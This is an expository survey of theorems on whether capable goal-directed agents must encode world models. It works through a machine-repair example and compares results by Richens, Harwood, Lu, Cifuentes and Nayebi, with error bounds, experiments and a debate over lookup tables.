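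The questioner learns from a goal of depth 9 that the fuse trips between 0.8% and 2.7% of the time. The 30% figure is an estimate from 20 attempts, but allowing for that uncertainty widens the range only to between 0.6% and 3.5%, which still excludes zero. Richens and colleagues are right that for any finite depth some transitions are too rare for the agent to need them, but how rare depends on the goals. With a depth of 41, the questioner could compare the fuse with runs of up to 20 successful restarts and detect probabilities below one in a billion.

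### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues show that this is not just a gap in the proof, because agents with such short goals don't need a world model. They consider myopic agents, which pursue only goals about the very next state, such as "the machine is working tomorrow". Their Theorem 2 establishes that even if a myopic agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy gives no bound on any transition probability.

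For example, a myopic technician restarts the broken machine if the goal is to have it working tomorrow. This choice shows only that restarting works at least as well as waiting. Restarts might succeed 30% of the time while waiting never works, or 90% of the time while waiting works 80% of the time.

The proof of the general result uses a world in which all actions have the same effects on tomorrow's state, so every policy is optimal for every myopic goal. Any policy the questioner sees could therefore have come from an optimal agent in such a world. The shared effects can be anything, so p can have any value from 0 to 1. The argument also works without exact ties. If we shrink the true differences between the actions almost to nothing, the agent's preferences stay the same, and p can still have any value strictly between 0 and 1.

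The agent in the 2024 pump example also makes one-step decisions, but its guesses reveal the pump's probabilities exactly because the questioner can mix interventions in known proportions and measure the unknown probability against them. The 2025 setting has no interventions, so the questioner has to count successes over repeated attempts instead. Even learning whether p is above or below a half takes one attempt, which requires a goal of depth 3.

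### How much one policy reveals

A myopic agent's policy gives some information about the transition probabilities taken together. For example, learning that restarting beats waiting excludes every world in which waiting is better. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can even partially determine the transition probabilities from such a policy, which is correct for each probability separately but misleading about the policy as a whole. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate exactly how much information of this kind an optimal policy contains in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*.

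Harwood and colleagues study an agent with one fixed goal, to collect as much reward as possible. The reward depends on the state and is not the same in every state. The agent sees the whole state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state. The questioner starts by treating every possible transition function as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal. The paper proves that the questioner gains exactly S × log₂ A bits, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

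The proof has two steps.

1. In almost every world, exactly one policy is optimal. The difference between the rewards of two policies is a smooth function of the transition probabilities, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of worlds with total probability zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct a world in which the two policies do differently.
2. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the worlds. Take a world where one policy is optimal and swap the effects of its actions with those of another policy's actions. The other policy is then optimal in the new world. Swapping doesn't change how likely a world is, so the two shares are equal.

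There are Aˢ possible policies, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possible worlds to 1/Aˢ of them. This gives log₂(Aˢ) = S log₂ A bits of information about the world.

The machine has two states and two actions, so one optimal policy carries 2 bits. One bit is whether restarting or waiting is better when the machine is broken. If restarting is better, its chance of success can still have any value, as Theorem 2 requires, but high values become more likely, and the questioner's average estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Harwood and colleagues count this kind of evidence, while Theorem 2 is only about which values a questioner can exclude with certainty.

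The number of bits is the same whether the agent maximises total reward over a fixed number of steps, discounted reward or long-run average reward. It is also the same for an agent that cares only about the next step, provided it might start in any state. A single far-sighted policy therefore contains no more information about the world than a short-sighted one, though the information may be about different features of the world.

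An optimal policy for a single task carries very little information about the world. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. One optimal policy carries about 46 bits, or a fortieth of a bit per probability, but specifying a single probability to within a twentieth of its range takes more than 4 bits. An agent that does one task perfectly could therefore know almost nothing else about its world. We would have to give it many different tasks to force it to learn an accurate model.

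The exact figure holds if the questioner starts out ignorant, or has other starting beliefs that treat all actions alike. But people usually know something about actions in advance, such as that a broken machine rarely repairs itself. Someone who already expects restarting to beat waiting learns less from seeing a technician restart the machine. For any starting beliefs, S × log₂ A remains an upper limit, because there are only A^S deterministic policies to tell apart. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a policy reveals if it is only close to optimal, or if the agent has a memory or acts at random.

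They also criticise the goals in the 2025 theorem as unnatural compared with maximising a reward. The theorem depends on what an agent does when given those goals, so it matters what they would be like in practice.

### Long descriptions or tiny odds

The goal "restart today and then succeed at most 6 times in 20, or wait today and then succeed more than 6 times" is short in English, but the theorem's goal language needs 2ⁿ sequences to express such a goal for n attempts, one for every order of successes and failures. The 69 attempts needed to detect the 1% fuse would need about 6 × 10²⁰, far too many to write down. A system could receive the goal in a more compact form, but it would then have to handle counting as well as sequences.

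Algorithm 2, the simplified procedure, avoids this by using goals with only two sequences. For the machine it works as follows.

1. The questioner first finds out whether p is above or below a half, with a goal that involves a single attempt. Here it is below.
2. The questioner then offers a choice between k successes in a row and 20 failures in a row, and raises k from 1. The chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. Five successes in a row are more likely than that, at 0.0024, but six are slightly less likely, at 0.0007. The technician therefore switches to the failures at k = 6.
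3. The true balance between the two alternatives lies somewhere between 5 and 6 successes. The questioner takes the midpoint and solves p⁵·⁵ = (1 − p)²⁰, which gives p = 0.289.

Richens and colleagues give weaker error bounds for Algorithm 2 than for Algorithm 1, but Algorithm 2 does better on this example. With a failure rate of 0.5, the technician can switch only at 6 or 7. Each extra success multiplies the chance of the run by 0.3, so a technician who picked the wrong run more than a step or so from the balance point would fall below half the best chance. Switching at 6 or 7 gives estimates of 0.289 or 0.314, an error of at most 0.014, compared with 0.05 for Algorithm 1. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two sequences are enough to recover a model with an error of order (log n)/n, which falls faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. Using only these goals also makes the theorem's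 premise much weaker, since their number grows exponentially with depth while the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially.

Algorithm 2 is worse at detecting rare transitions. In the fuse example, it compares the 0.01 probability that one restart trips the fuse with the probability that n restarts in a row don't. The second probability falls below the first only at n = 459, while the crossover for Algorithm 1 is at n = 69.

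The greater problem with Algorithm 2 is that the agent must care about goals it will almost certainly fail to achieve. With 50 attempts, the run of failures has a chance of 0.7⁵⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. The failure rate is relative to the best possible chance of success, so a technician who achieves a chance of 1 in 100 million when 2 in 100 million was possible has a failure rate of 0.5, the same as one who succeeds half the time when success could have been certain. Nobody could check this by watching the technician, because it would take hundreds of millions of tries to see a handful of successes. An agent that ignored all such goals would do almost as well on any ordinary measure of performance.

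Algorithm 1 avoids this problem because one of its two alternatives always has at least a 50% chance of success, so an observer could see within a few dozen tries whether an agent was choosing badly. The choice is between goals that are reasonable to attempt but extremely long to write out, and goals that are short but nearly hopeless. A high score on everyday tasks isn't evidence of how well an agent would do on either kind.

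### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with 10 agents for each amount of training. They then gave the agents goals of depth 10 to 600 and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The table shows the mean error for a selection of settings.

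| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More training and deeper goals both reduced the error, but it hardly changed beyond a goal depth of about 200. Based on the theorem, we might expect it to keep falling towards zero.

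The agents' own errors explain this. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and answered each question by comparing its estimated chances for the two runs. Given deep enough goals, Algorithm 2 therefore returns the agent's estimate of p, and the remaining error is the difference between that estimate and the true value.

The size of the remaining error fits this explanation. The world has 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps provide about 100 observations of each, and 500 steps provide about 5. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 is wrong by about 0.03 on average with 100 observations and by about 0.13 with 5. The experiment's errors at large depth were 0.031 after 10,000 steps and 0.155 after 500. This comparison assumes that the reported average covers only outcomes that can occur, because including the many impossible ones would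 make the average much smaller. In the table, the error at large depth also roughly halves each time the amount of training quadruples, as sampling errors do.

At every level of training and every depth, the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's premise. We would expect this from small errors on long goals. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.05 but never came up in training, so the agent treats it as impossible. The agent then bets on 300 steps in a row without the outcome, which has a chance of about 2 in 10 million, instead of betting on seeing it at least once, and its failure rate is almost 1. At these depths, failure rates have to be calculated rather than estimated from samples, because the sequences of steps can have probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁶.

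Richens and colleagues stress that the procedure recovered a fairly accurate model anyway, and that the average failure rate matters more in practice than the worst one. For each amount of training, they found the greatest depth at which the average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The recovered model's error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, the same rate as in the theorem. But these agents differed only in their amount of training, which improves both an agent's model and its performance on long goals. The matching rate is therefore weak evidence that the theorem explains the relationship.

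The choice of agent limits the experiment more. Every agent had an explicit model of the world and planned with it, although Richens and colleagues' conference poster describes the experiment as applying the results to "real agents". The procedure used only the agents' answers, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model from behaviour, even when the agents fail completely on some goals. It leaves open whether this would work with a model-free agent, which learns by trial and error which action to take for each goal. Such an agent might give answers that fit no single value of p, for example by switching back and forth as k rises, even if its average failure rate were just as low.

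Richens and colleagues suggest running the procedure on agents that several groups have trained to follow new temporal-logic goals without further training. This would test whether agents that are competent at such goals have a recoverable model when nobody has built one in.

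## Extensions to uneven skill, random policies and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to some depth, never acts at random and always sees the whole state. Real agents usually violate all three assumptions. A household robot may clean well but cook badly, and it can't see inside a closed cupboard. Many training methods also produce policies that sample actions from a probability distribution. Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions, but they usually prove weaker or narrower guarantees.

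### Agents that are good at some things

Lu and colleagues claim that no realistic agent is uniformly competent. In support, they prove that if an agent isn't optimal and its actions depend only on the goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse than that on some goal. They construct this goal by requiring the agent to repeat a goal at which it is worse than the best policy. If it is 10% worse, its chance of success is at most 48% of the best possible after 7 repetitions and less than 1% after 44.

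This assumes that the agent handles each repetition exactly as it would the goal alone, which a goal-conditioned agent need not do. The result still holds, because an agent without memory always does the same thing when the machine is broken. It can't restart the machine once and later leave it broken for a day, so its failure rate on a goal that requires both is 1. The agents in the 2025 theorem remember their history, so the result doesn't apply to them. An agent that was perfect at every goal except one, where it was 10% worse than the best policy, would have a failure rate of 0.1 at any depth. A better reason to doubt uniform competence is that small errors in an agent's beliefs make it fail almost surely on some very long goals.

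Lu and colleagues address this by requiring competence one transition at a time. For each transition, they consider only goals whose best chance of success depends solely on that transition's probability. "Succeed in at most 6 of 20 restarts" qualifies, because returning to the broken machine doesn't reduce the chance of success. The goal that compared a tripped fuse with a run of successful restarts doesn't qualify, because it depends on two probabilities.

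Their test goals offer a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts, with the first action again committing the agent to one of them. Exactly r successes are more likely than r + 1 if p is below (r + 1) ÷ (n + 1), and less likely if p is above it, so each choice shows on which side of a known number p lies. With 20 attempts and p = 0.3, an optimal technician prefers exactly six successes to exactly five, which puts p above 6/21, and prefers exactly six to exactly seven, which puts p below 7/21. The questioner takes the midpoint of this range, 0.310. (The algorithm that Lu and colleagues print for their experiments subtracts one success too many and would give 0.262. Their reported errors are too small for the experiments to have contained this mistake.)

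For an agent with a failure rate δ below 0.5 on these goals, the error is at most

1 ÷ (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) ÷ (1 − 2δ).

The first term comes from the spacing of the known numbers, and the second from the agent's mistakes. With 20 attempts and δ = 0.1, the technician can switch only at r = 5 or r = 6, so the actual error is at most 0.038, about two-thirds of the bound.

The second term doesn't shrink with longer goals because neighbouring outcomes, such as 600 and 601 successes in 2,000 attempts, are almost equally likely. Suppose a technician believes that restarts succeed 28% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. The technician's worst failure rate on these goals is about 0.06 with 100 attempts and about 0.09 with 2,000, and it stays below 0.1 with any number of attempts. The goals are therefore much fairer to realistic agents than those of the 2025 proof, but they can't reveal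 small errors with any number of attempts.

### Checking which transitions an agent knows

Lu and colleagues use the theorem to certify transitions. The questioner records the agent's choices, works out which values of p are consistent with the assumed failure rate, and certifies the transition if the true p is among them. The questioner must therefore already know p, from a simulator or from logged data. The method is suited to audits in a test environment, which check whether the agent knows what the questioner knows. It can't reveal anything about the world that the questioner doesn't know.

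The true value matters because an agent's choices can look sensible under a false model. If the technician believes that restarts succeed 35% of the time and the questioner assumes the technician is optimal, the questioner will estimate p at 0.357, and all the technician's choices will look perfect. Lu and colleagues prove that a model that makes a poor agent look good must be wrong about some transition, by at least an amount that falls in proportion to the length of the goals. They also state that one can always construct such a model, but their proof only shows how wrong it would have to be.

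Their main experiment used a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Ten agents each estimated its transition probabilities from 4,000 random steps and planned with the estimates. The table shows the share of transitions that passed the certificate.

| Attempts | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26.0% | 35.7% | 46.0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 18.0% | 29.2% |
| 400 | 3.2% | 13.0% | 24.7% |

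Among certified transitions, the new bound was much closer to the actual error than the 2025 bound. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, it exceeded the mean error by 0.0035, while the 2025 bound exceeded it by 0.0531. Certified transitions also had smaller errors than uncertified ones, but this follows from the method, because the certificate uses the true probability to discard estimates far from it.

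Sampling luck explains the pass rates. The 4,000 steps give about 40 observations for each state-action pair, so an estimate of a 30% probability has a standard error of about 0.07. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the certificate accepts estimates in a band about 0.05 wide around the true value, and an estimate with this standard error passes about 29% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the certificate identifies accurate estimates, but these agents had no special skills to identify.

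In a maze with 625 squares, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where the transitions had passed, and a pen and paper where they had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it kept walking into walls on the way to the pen and paper. The agent planned with its own estimates, so we would expect it to do better where they were accurate.

The results of a further test, based on Atari games, don't fit the theorem. With δ = 0.01, the mean error rose from 0.028 at 10 attempts to 0.053 at 100, although the theorem limits the error of any certified transition to 0.008 at 100 attempts. Lu and colleagues write that the results support their main claims, but errors this large can't come from correctly certified transitions.

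Another way to allow for uneven skill is to require a model of only part of the world. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study agents that carry out instructions in ordinary language, such as those built on large language models (LLMs). They prove that an agent that can do this across tasks must have a partial world model, which predicts well for the states and actions that serve what users want. In tabletop robotics tasks, agents that planned with partial models considered fewer options at each step and earned higher rewards than agents that planned with full world models.

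### Agents that act at random

A technician who flips a coin to choose the first action picks the better alternative half the time, whatever the goal. If they then follow through as well as possible, their failure rate on the test goals is never above 0.5, but their choices reveal nothing about restarts. The 2025 theorem covers any failure rate below 1, so it would be false if it included such random policies.

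Cifuentes uses the goals from the original proof to show that a failure rate below 0.5 on every goal is enough. The questioner now needs to know how often the agent takes each first action, and looks for the point where its preference changes. If δ = 0.2, the agent must favour the better alternative whenever that alternative's probability is above 0.625. With n = 20 restarts, the technician must favour waiting up to k = 4 and restarting from k = 7, but could favour either at 5 and 6. Cifuentes divides the largest k at which the technician favours waiting by n, which gives 0.20, 0.25 or 0.30.

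The general bound on the error is

√(2p(1 − p)L ÷ n) + 2L ÷ 3n + 1 ÷ n, where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ).

For this technician, it is 0.23 with 20 attempts and 0.015 with 2,000. As δ approaches 0.5, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

Cifuentes finds it reasonable that the bound is weaker for random agents, because random methods often need less understanding to solve a problem than deterministic ones do. For example, a simple randomised test for whether a number is prime uses well-known facts about arithmetic, while the corresponding deterministic test uses deeper mathematics. But a weaker bound doesn't show that random agents know less, and a random agent's choices can be more informative than an optimal agent's.

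Suppose the technician bets on each alternative with a probability equal to its chance of success. At k = 6, they restart 61% of the time and wait 39%. The probabilities of waiting for every k from 0 to 20 add up to the average number of successes in 20 restarts, which is 6. Dividing by 20 gives p = 0.3 exactly, whereas an optimal technician's choices only place p between 0.279 and 0.328. The random technician's failure rate is about 16% on the worst of these goals and 4% on average.

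### Agents that are good on average

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses this sum as the general way to recover p, and replaces the limit on the worst failure rate with a limit on the average. The average runs over every transition and every value of k, all with equal weight, and the agent may act at random. (Nayebi also subtracts a half from the sum before dividing, the same small error as in the 2025 pseudocode.)

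The proof depends on a simple formula for the cost of a wrong bet. Suppose the better of two opposite bets wins with probability 1/2 + m, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w. The agent then wins with probability 1/2 + m − 2mw. Its failure rate is therefore

w × 4m ÷ (1 + 2m).

Always making the worse bet lowers the chance of success by 36% from the best possible at k = 6, where the odds are 61 to 39, and by almost 100% at k = 15. So an agent with a low average failure rate can bet wrongly often only at values of k where the two alternatives are about equally likely. For n attempts, the number of such values grows only as √n, which limits the error in the recovered probability.

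One version of Nayebi's bound limits the average error to 1.73 ÷ √n + 1.5D, plus a term of order 1/n, where n is the number of attempts and D is the average failure rate. With 2,000 attempts and D = 0.05, the limit is about 0.11.

An average limit is much easier to meet than a limit on every goal, but it guarantees less, for two reasons.

First, long goals no longer magnify small errors. With 2,000 attempts, a technician who believes that restarts succeed 35% of the time chooses wrongly only when k is between 600 and 700. The technician fails almost completely on most of those goals, but they cover only 5% of all values of k, so the average failure rate is just under 5%. With 20,000 attempts it would still be about 5%. Richens and colleagues' conclusion that even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model therefore depends on measuring the worst case.

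Second, the error is an average over transitions. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions, so an agent with an average error of 0.005 could be completely wrong about ten of them. Many of the others may never happen, which makes them easy to get right.

Nayebi also shows a limit on the causal knowledge a questioner can recover in this way. Suppose a machine works tomorrow with probability 1/2, whether the technician restarts it or waits. In one world, a hidden coin toss alone decides whether it works. In another, it works only with a restart if the coin lands heads, and only without one if it lands tails. The transition probabilities are the same in both worlds, so the same policy is optimal for every goal. But if a restarted machine works, it would have worked without the restart only in the first world. Questions about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently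 are called counterfactual. They form the third level of the causal hierarchy, and no questioner can answer them from the transition function alone.

### Hidden states

Cifuentes proves that the result for random agents holds unchanged when the agent can't see the whole state, even if all states look the same to it. Suppose the technician can't tell whether the machine is running. They can still choose between "at most 6 of 20 restarts succeed" and "more than 6 succeed", and then press the restart button every day. Eventually they will have pressed it on 20 days when the machine was broken, and someone who can see the machine counts how many of those restarts succeeded.

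The technician needs to know the success rate only for the first choice, and may never find out whether they achieved the goal. The theorem holds because its goals refer to the true state. Cifuentes points out that it fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If the technician always sees the same thing, every policy is equally good at goals about what they see, so an optimal technician may know nothing about restarts. It is an open question which transitions a questioner could recover from goals of this kind.

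Nayebi uses goals about observations and changes what the questioner tries to recover. Each goal is a bet on a test, made up of a fixed series of actions and a set of possible observations, such as "restart the machine twice, and the lamp is green at the end". The agent bets on whether the observations will fall in the set, and the bet has no effect on the environment, so it is an unmediated decision like those in the 2024 theorems. Nayebi's "predictive world model" is whatever lets the agent tell how likely each test is to succeed, given everything it has observed so far.

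By the formula for the loss from a wrong bet, an agent with a low average failure rate must usually bet correctly on tests that aren't close to 50–50. For example, if half of the tests have a success probability of at least 75% or at most 25%, an agent with an average failure rate of 2% can bet wrongly on at most 6% of that half. The evaluation must include both tests that are likely to succeed and tests that are likely to fail. Otherwise an agent that always gave the same answer could score well, like the trivial regulators in the good regulator theorem.

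Nayebi proves that even an optimal agent's bets don't always determine its predictions, using an environment of the following kind. Suppose a sealed machine is either sound or faulty, and the first action of any kind opens it and shows which. The best bet on every test is the one that wins if the machine is sound, whether the probability that it is sound is 0.6 or 0.9, so correct bets don't reveal the probability.

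To recover the probabilities, the questioner lets the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the sealed machine is sound with probability 0.6, an optimal agent prefers it to a lottery with a 55% chance, but prefers a lottery with a 75% chance to the machine. If the probability is 0.9, the agent prefers the machine to either lottery. With K lotteries, whose chances are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the questioner estimates the probability as how often the agent chooses the test, averaged over the lotteries. The mean squared error is at most 2D + 1 ÷ (4K²), where D is again the average failure rate. For an optimal agent and 20 lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.025. With an average failure rate of 1%, the limit rises to 0.14.

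The lottery serves the same purpose as the mixtures of interventions in the pump example, so the tests can be short and the questioner doesn't have to count successes over many attempts. A technician who looks only one day ahead would reveal how often restarts succeed if the questioner could offer lotteries as alternatives to restarting.

The method recovers one prediction at a time. Nayebi also proves that the rules for updating all the agent's predictions after each action and observation can be recovered, but only in environments where these rules are linear and a fixed list of tests summarises the whole past. The questioner also needs to put the agent through several suitable histories, so Nayebi suggests this second method for limited tasks that can be restarted.

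### What an agent must remember

When part of the state is hidden, the agent may need to remember what it saw earlier. Nayebi's fifth theorem gives a minimum failure rate for agents that forget something they need.

Suppose a broken machine restarts 90% of the time if its belt is sound and 10% of the time if the belt is worn. The technician can't see the belt, but a worn belt would have squealed yesterday, when the machine was still running. Today the machine is broken and silent whether or not the belt is worn, and the technician has to bet on whether the next restart will work.

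1. Suppose the technician's memory is the same whether or not the machine squealed yesterday. Their bet can depend on the past only through memory, so they bet on success with the same probability q in both cases.
2. If the belt is sound, betting on failure is wrong, which the technician does with probability 1 − q. If the belt is worn, betting on success is wrong, which they do with probability q. The average of these two probabilities is 1/2 for any q.
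3. The better bet wins with probability 0.9 in both cases, so m = 0.4, and each wrong bet costs 4m ÷ (1 + 2m) = 0.89 of the best possible chance. The technician's average failure rate over the two cases is therefore 0.44.
4. In general, let A be the share of the evaluation in which the agent's memory is the same after two different histories although the correct bets are opposite, with m at least g each time. Failure rates are never negative elsewhere, so the average failure rate is at least A × 2g ÷ (1 + 2g).

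An agent with an average failure rate of 5% can therefore confuse histories like these in at most about 11% of the evaluation. This limit holds however random the agent's policy is, because q cancelled out in the second step.

Nayebi calls the memory that this theorem requires belief-like, by analogy with agents that track the probability of every possible hidden state, but the proof establishes a weaker requirement. The technician needs to remember only whether the machine squealed, and if no test depended on the belt, they could forget that too.

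### What Nayebi proves and what he suggests

Three corollaries have names that go beyond their content.

- **Modularity.** If tests fall into groups, for example about belts and about fuses, a low average failure rate forces the memory to make the distinctions that each group needs. A single undivided memory that stored both facts would satisfy this condition, so the corollary doesn't show that the agent has separate parts.
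- **Tracking conditions.** If the same test has opposite correct answers under two lasting conditions, the memory must distinguish between them. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions, which influence many decisions at once, and says that this is a claim about how behaviour is organised and not about feelings. An agent that remembered whether it was the rainy season would satisfy it.
- **Convergence.** Suppose two agents are almost perfect at the same tests, and neither has a memory that makes any distinction the tests don't require. Their memories then match, apart from the labels. The second assumption does much of the work, since real systems store plenty that no test requires.

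In the discussion, Nayebi predicts that such features will appear in AI systems of many designs as they become more capable, and links this to similarities found between artificial networks and brains. The theorems support the prediction only to the extent that real tasks resemble the tests, and the paper reports no experiments on whether they do.

### The results side by side

In the table, n is the number of attempts, δ the highest failure rate on any of the relevant goals, D the average failure rate, and L the logarithm in Cifuentes's bound. All the results assume finitely many states or values. The results about transitions also assume that the agent can reach any state from any other.

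| Result | Agent | Environment | What a questioner can recover | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Optimal after every mixture of local interventions | Decision unmediated, all common causes included | Causal model of the utility's ancestors | None, for almost all environments |
| Richens and Everitt | Regret at most R after the same changes | The same | Approximate causal model, with weak links possibly missing | Proportional to R for small R |
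| Ceriscioli and Mohan | Optimal after every shift | Decisions may change it, in ways the questioner already knows | The rest of the causal model | None, for almost all environments |
| Richens and colleagues | Deterministic, δ below 1 on all goals up to depth 2n + 1 | Fully visible | Every transition probability | √(p(1 − p) ÷ (n(1 − δ))) |
| Richens and colleagues | Optimal, but only for goals about the next state | Fully visible | No single transition probability | No bound |
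| Harwood and colleagues | Optimal for one reward | Fully visible | S × log₂ A bits about the whole transition function | No bound for a single probability |
| Cifuentes | May act at random, δ below 0.5 | May be partly hidden, but goals refer to true states | Every transition probability | √(2p(1 − p)L ÷ n) + 2L ÷ 3n + 1 ÷ n |
| Cifuentes | Deterministic, δ below 0.5 on goals with two sequences | Fully visible | Every transition probability | Order (log n) ÷ n |
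| Lu and colleagues | Deterministic, δ below 0.5 on goals about one transition | Fully visible, and checking δ requires the true p | That transition's probability | 1 ÷ (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) ÷ (1 − 2δ) |
| Nayebi | May act at random, average failure rate D | Fully visible | Transition probabilities, accurate on average | Order 1 ÷ √n, plus a multiple of D |
| Nayebi | May act at random, average failure rate D on bets against K lotteries | May be partly hidden | Probabilities of future observations | Mean squared error 2D + 1 ÷ (4K²) |
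| Nayebi | May act at random, low average failure rate on pairs of histories | May be partly hidden | Which histories the agent's memory must distinguish | Confused share at most D(1 + 2g) ÷ 2g |

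## What it means to say that a policy contains a world model

All the results in the table above start from an agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Yet Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents "contain" world models. Whether that word is justified depends on what a world model is and what it takes to contain one.

### What the authors claim

Because their 2025 procedure works, Richens and colleagues infer that the policy encodes the transition probabilities. They conclude that learning the policy is informationally equivalent to learning a world model. Richens and Everitt had already reached the same conclusion for causal models.

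The policy and the model aren't strictly equivalent, even apart from the accuracy lost in each conversion. The policy determines the model, but the model only narrows the policy down to a set of equally good ones. In the machine example, restarting a working machine has the same effect as waiting. If the goal is only to keep the machine running, one perfect technician may restart it every morning while another leaves it alone, and nobody could tell from the transition probabilities which habit a technician has.

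The proofs also establish only that a finished policy contains certain information, not that the agent learned it. An engineer who knew the success rate of restarts could have programmed that rate in. If the agent started without this information, it must have come from training.

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves the existence of a world model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They also decline to make deeper claims about what the agent knows. *Turns out general agents contain world models*, a sympathetic blog post about the paper, repeats the caveat about use.

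Part of the dispute is about terminology. In reinforcement learning, a world model is usually a component that an agent consults when it plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), for instance, has separate sections on learning policies directly from demonstrations, learning world models for planning, and language models as "implicit" world models. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, often use the term for a representation of the current state, such as the position of the discs on a game board. Richens and colleagues use it for any sufficiently accurate estimate of the transition probabilities, so their theorem does not prove that an agent has a component it consults when it plans.

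### Could the agent be a lookup table?

Suppose a technician doesn't know how often restarts succeed but has a booklet with 21 entries, each giving the right first action for one of the goals about 20 restarts. The booklet lists "wait" for k = 0 to 5 and "restart" from k = 6 on. A questioner who runs the procedure on this technician finds the switch at 6 and concludes that restarts succeed between 28% and 33% of the time. The proof applies equally to this technician and to one who calculates the odds.

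The theorem is about information, and the booklet contains information about the world, though many people would deny that its owner has a world model. If restarts succeeded 70% of the time, the correct booklet would have its switch at 14. Someone who filled in the 21 entries by flipping coins would get them all right about once in two million tries.

The writer could also have produced the booklet without estimating the success rate, by trying each goal many times with each first action and noting which action worked more often, as a model-free learner does. Richens and colleagues are therefore right that even this learner ends up with the information in a world model, and their critics are right that a list of 21 words can be a world model in this sense.

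A different reply is that no table could be large enough for a general agent. Even in the machine's tiny world, the number of rows in a table covering every goal of depth 3 would have more than 33,000 digits. A system that is good at all of these goals has to calculate its answers somehow.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, an online post, turns this idea into a test. A lookup table has to store every question and answer, so its minimum length grows with the number of questions, whereas a program that calculates its answers has a fixed length. A system therefore can't be a lookup table if it correctly answers more questions than a table of its length could hold.

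The post derives the minimum length by giving the most common entries the shortest codes. If the table covers N different goals and has two possible answers, each correct for half the goals, it has 2N entries, made up of N goals and N answers. Each goal appears once and needs log₂(2N) bits. Each of the two possible answers makes up a quarter of the entries and needs 2 bits each time it appears. The total is N × (log₂N + 3) bits. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits, so a questioner would need about 500 million correct answers, each to a different goal, to rule out a table.

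Commenters on the post pointed out a loophole in this test. A program can simplify the question first and then look up the simplified version in a small table. The post's author agrees that ruling out tables anywhere in the program requires counting different outputs instead of different inputs. The test goals in the 2025 proof have only two possible first actions, so by this stricter standard no number of correct answers would rule out a table.

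One commenter doubts that the distinction matters, and calls calculating a function "only and exactly a very good compression algorithm for the lookup table". The booklet's 21 entries, for example, can be compressed to the rule "restart if k is at least 6". A similar rule, "restart if k is at least 0.3 times the number of attempts", is nearly right for any number of attempts, and it contains the success rate of restarts. Compressing a large enough set of correct answers can therefore produce something closer to a world model in the ordinary sense.

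The difference matters when somebody asks a new question, such as one about 30 attempts. The booklet's owner can't answer it, but a technician who knows the success rate can. *Behavior versus structure*, a web page on the same problem, makes the general point that agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to other inputs, while an agent-like structure does.

Whether one can infer such a structure from behaviour is an open question. The *agent structure problem* is the informal conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour "probably has agent-like structure". Scott Garrabrant wrote about the idea in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. The theorems don't settle the conjecture, because they use behaviour to draw conclusions about information, not about structure.

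### Does the algorithm do the modelling?

In the 2025 procedure, the questioner chooses which states to ask about, designs the goals, knows the mathematics of repeated attempts and divides the switch point by n. The technician only restarts or waits. It may therefore seem that the questioner builds the model.

The reply, as before, is that the questions are the same for every technician, so any difference in the answers must come from the technician. With 20 attempts there are 21 possible switch points, so specifying each transition probability at this resolution takes about 4.4 bits, all of which come from the agent.

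The reply works only for competent agents. A technician who always restarts, whatever the goal, appears to switch at k = 0, so the algorithm returns a success rate of 0. That number doesn't describe the machine or anything the technician has learned about it. The algorithm's output is therefore evidence of a world model only if there are separate grounds to believe that the agent achieves its goals.

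The questioner also chooses the variables, and the recovered model depends on that choice. For example, asking a doctor about sleep and headaches could produce a different causal model than asking the same doctor about sleep, stress, caffeine and blood pressure.

Both models could be correct, but they can't both be copies of the concepts the doctor thinks with. A recovered model is better understood as what an agent's choices imply about variables someone else chose. This is useful, but it is different from finding out how the agent itself divides up the world.

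### Information that the agent can't use

Two things can be informationally equivalent even when calculating one from the other is impractical. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, and anyone with a few minutes and a pencil can find them. The product of two primes with hundreds of digits each also determines its factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer, so a person who has only the product can't use that information.

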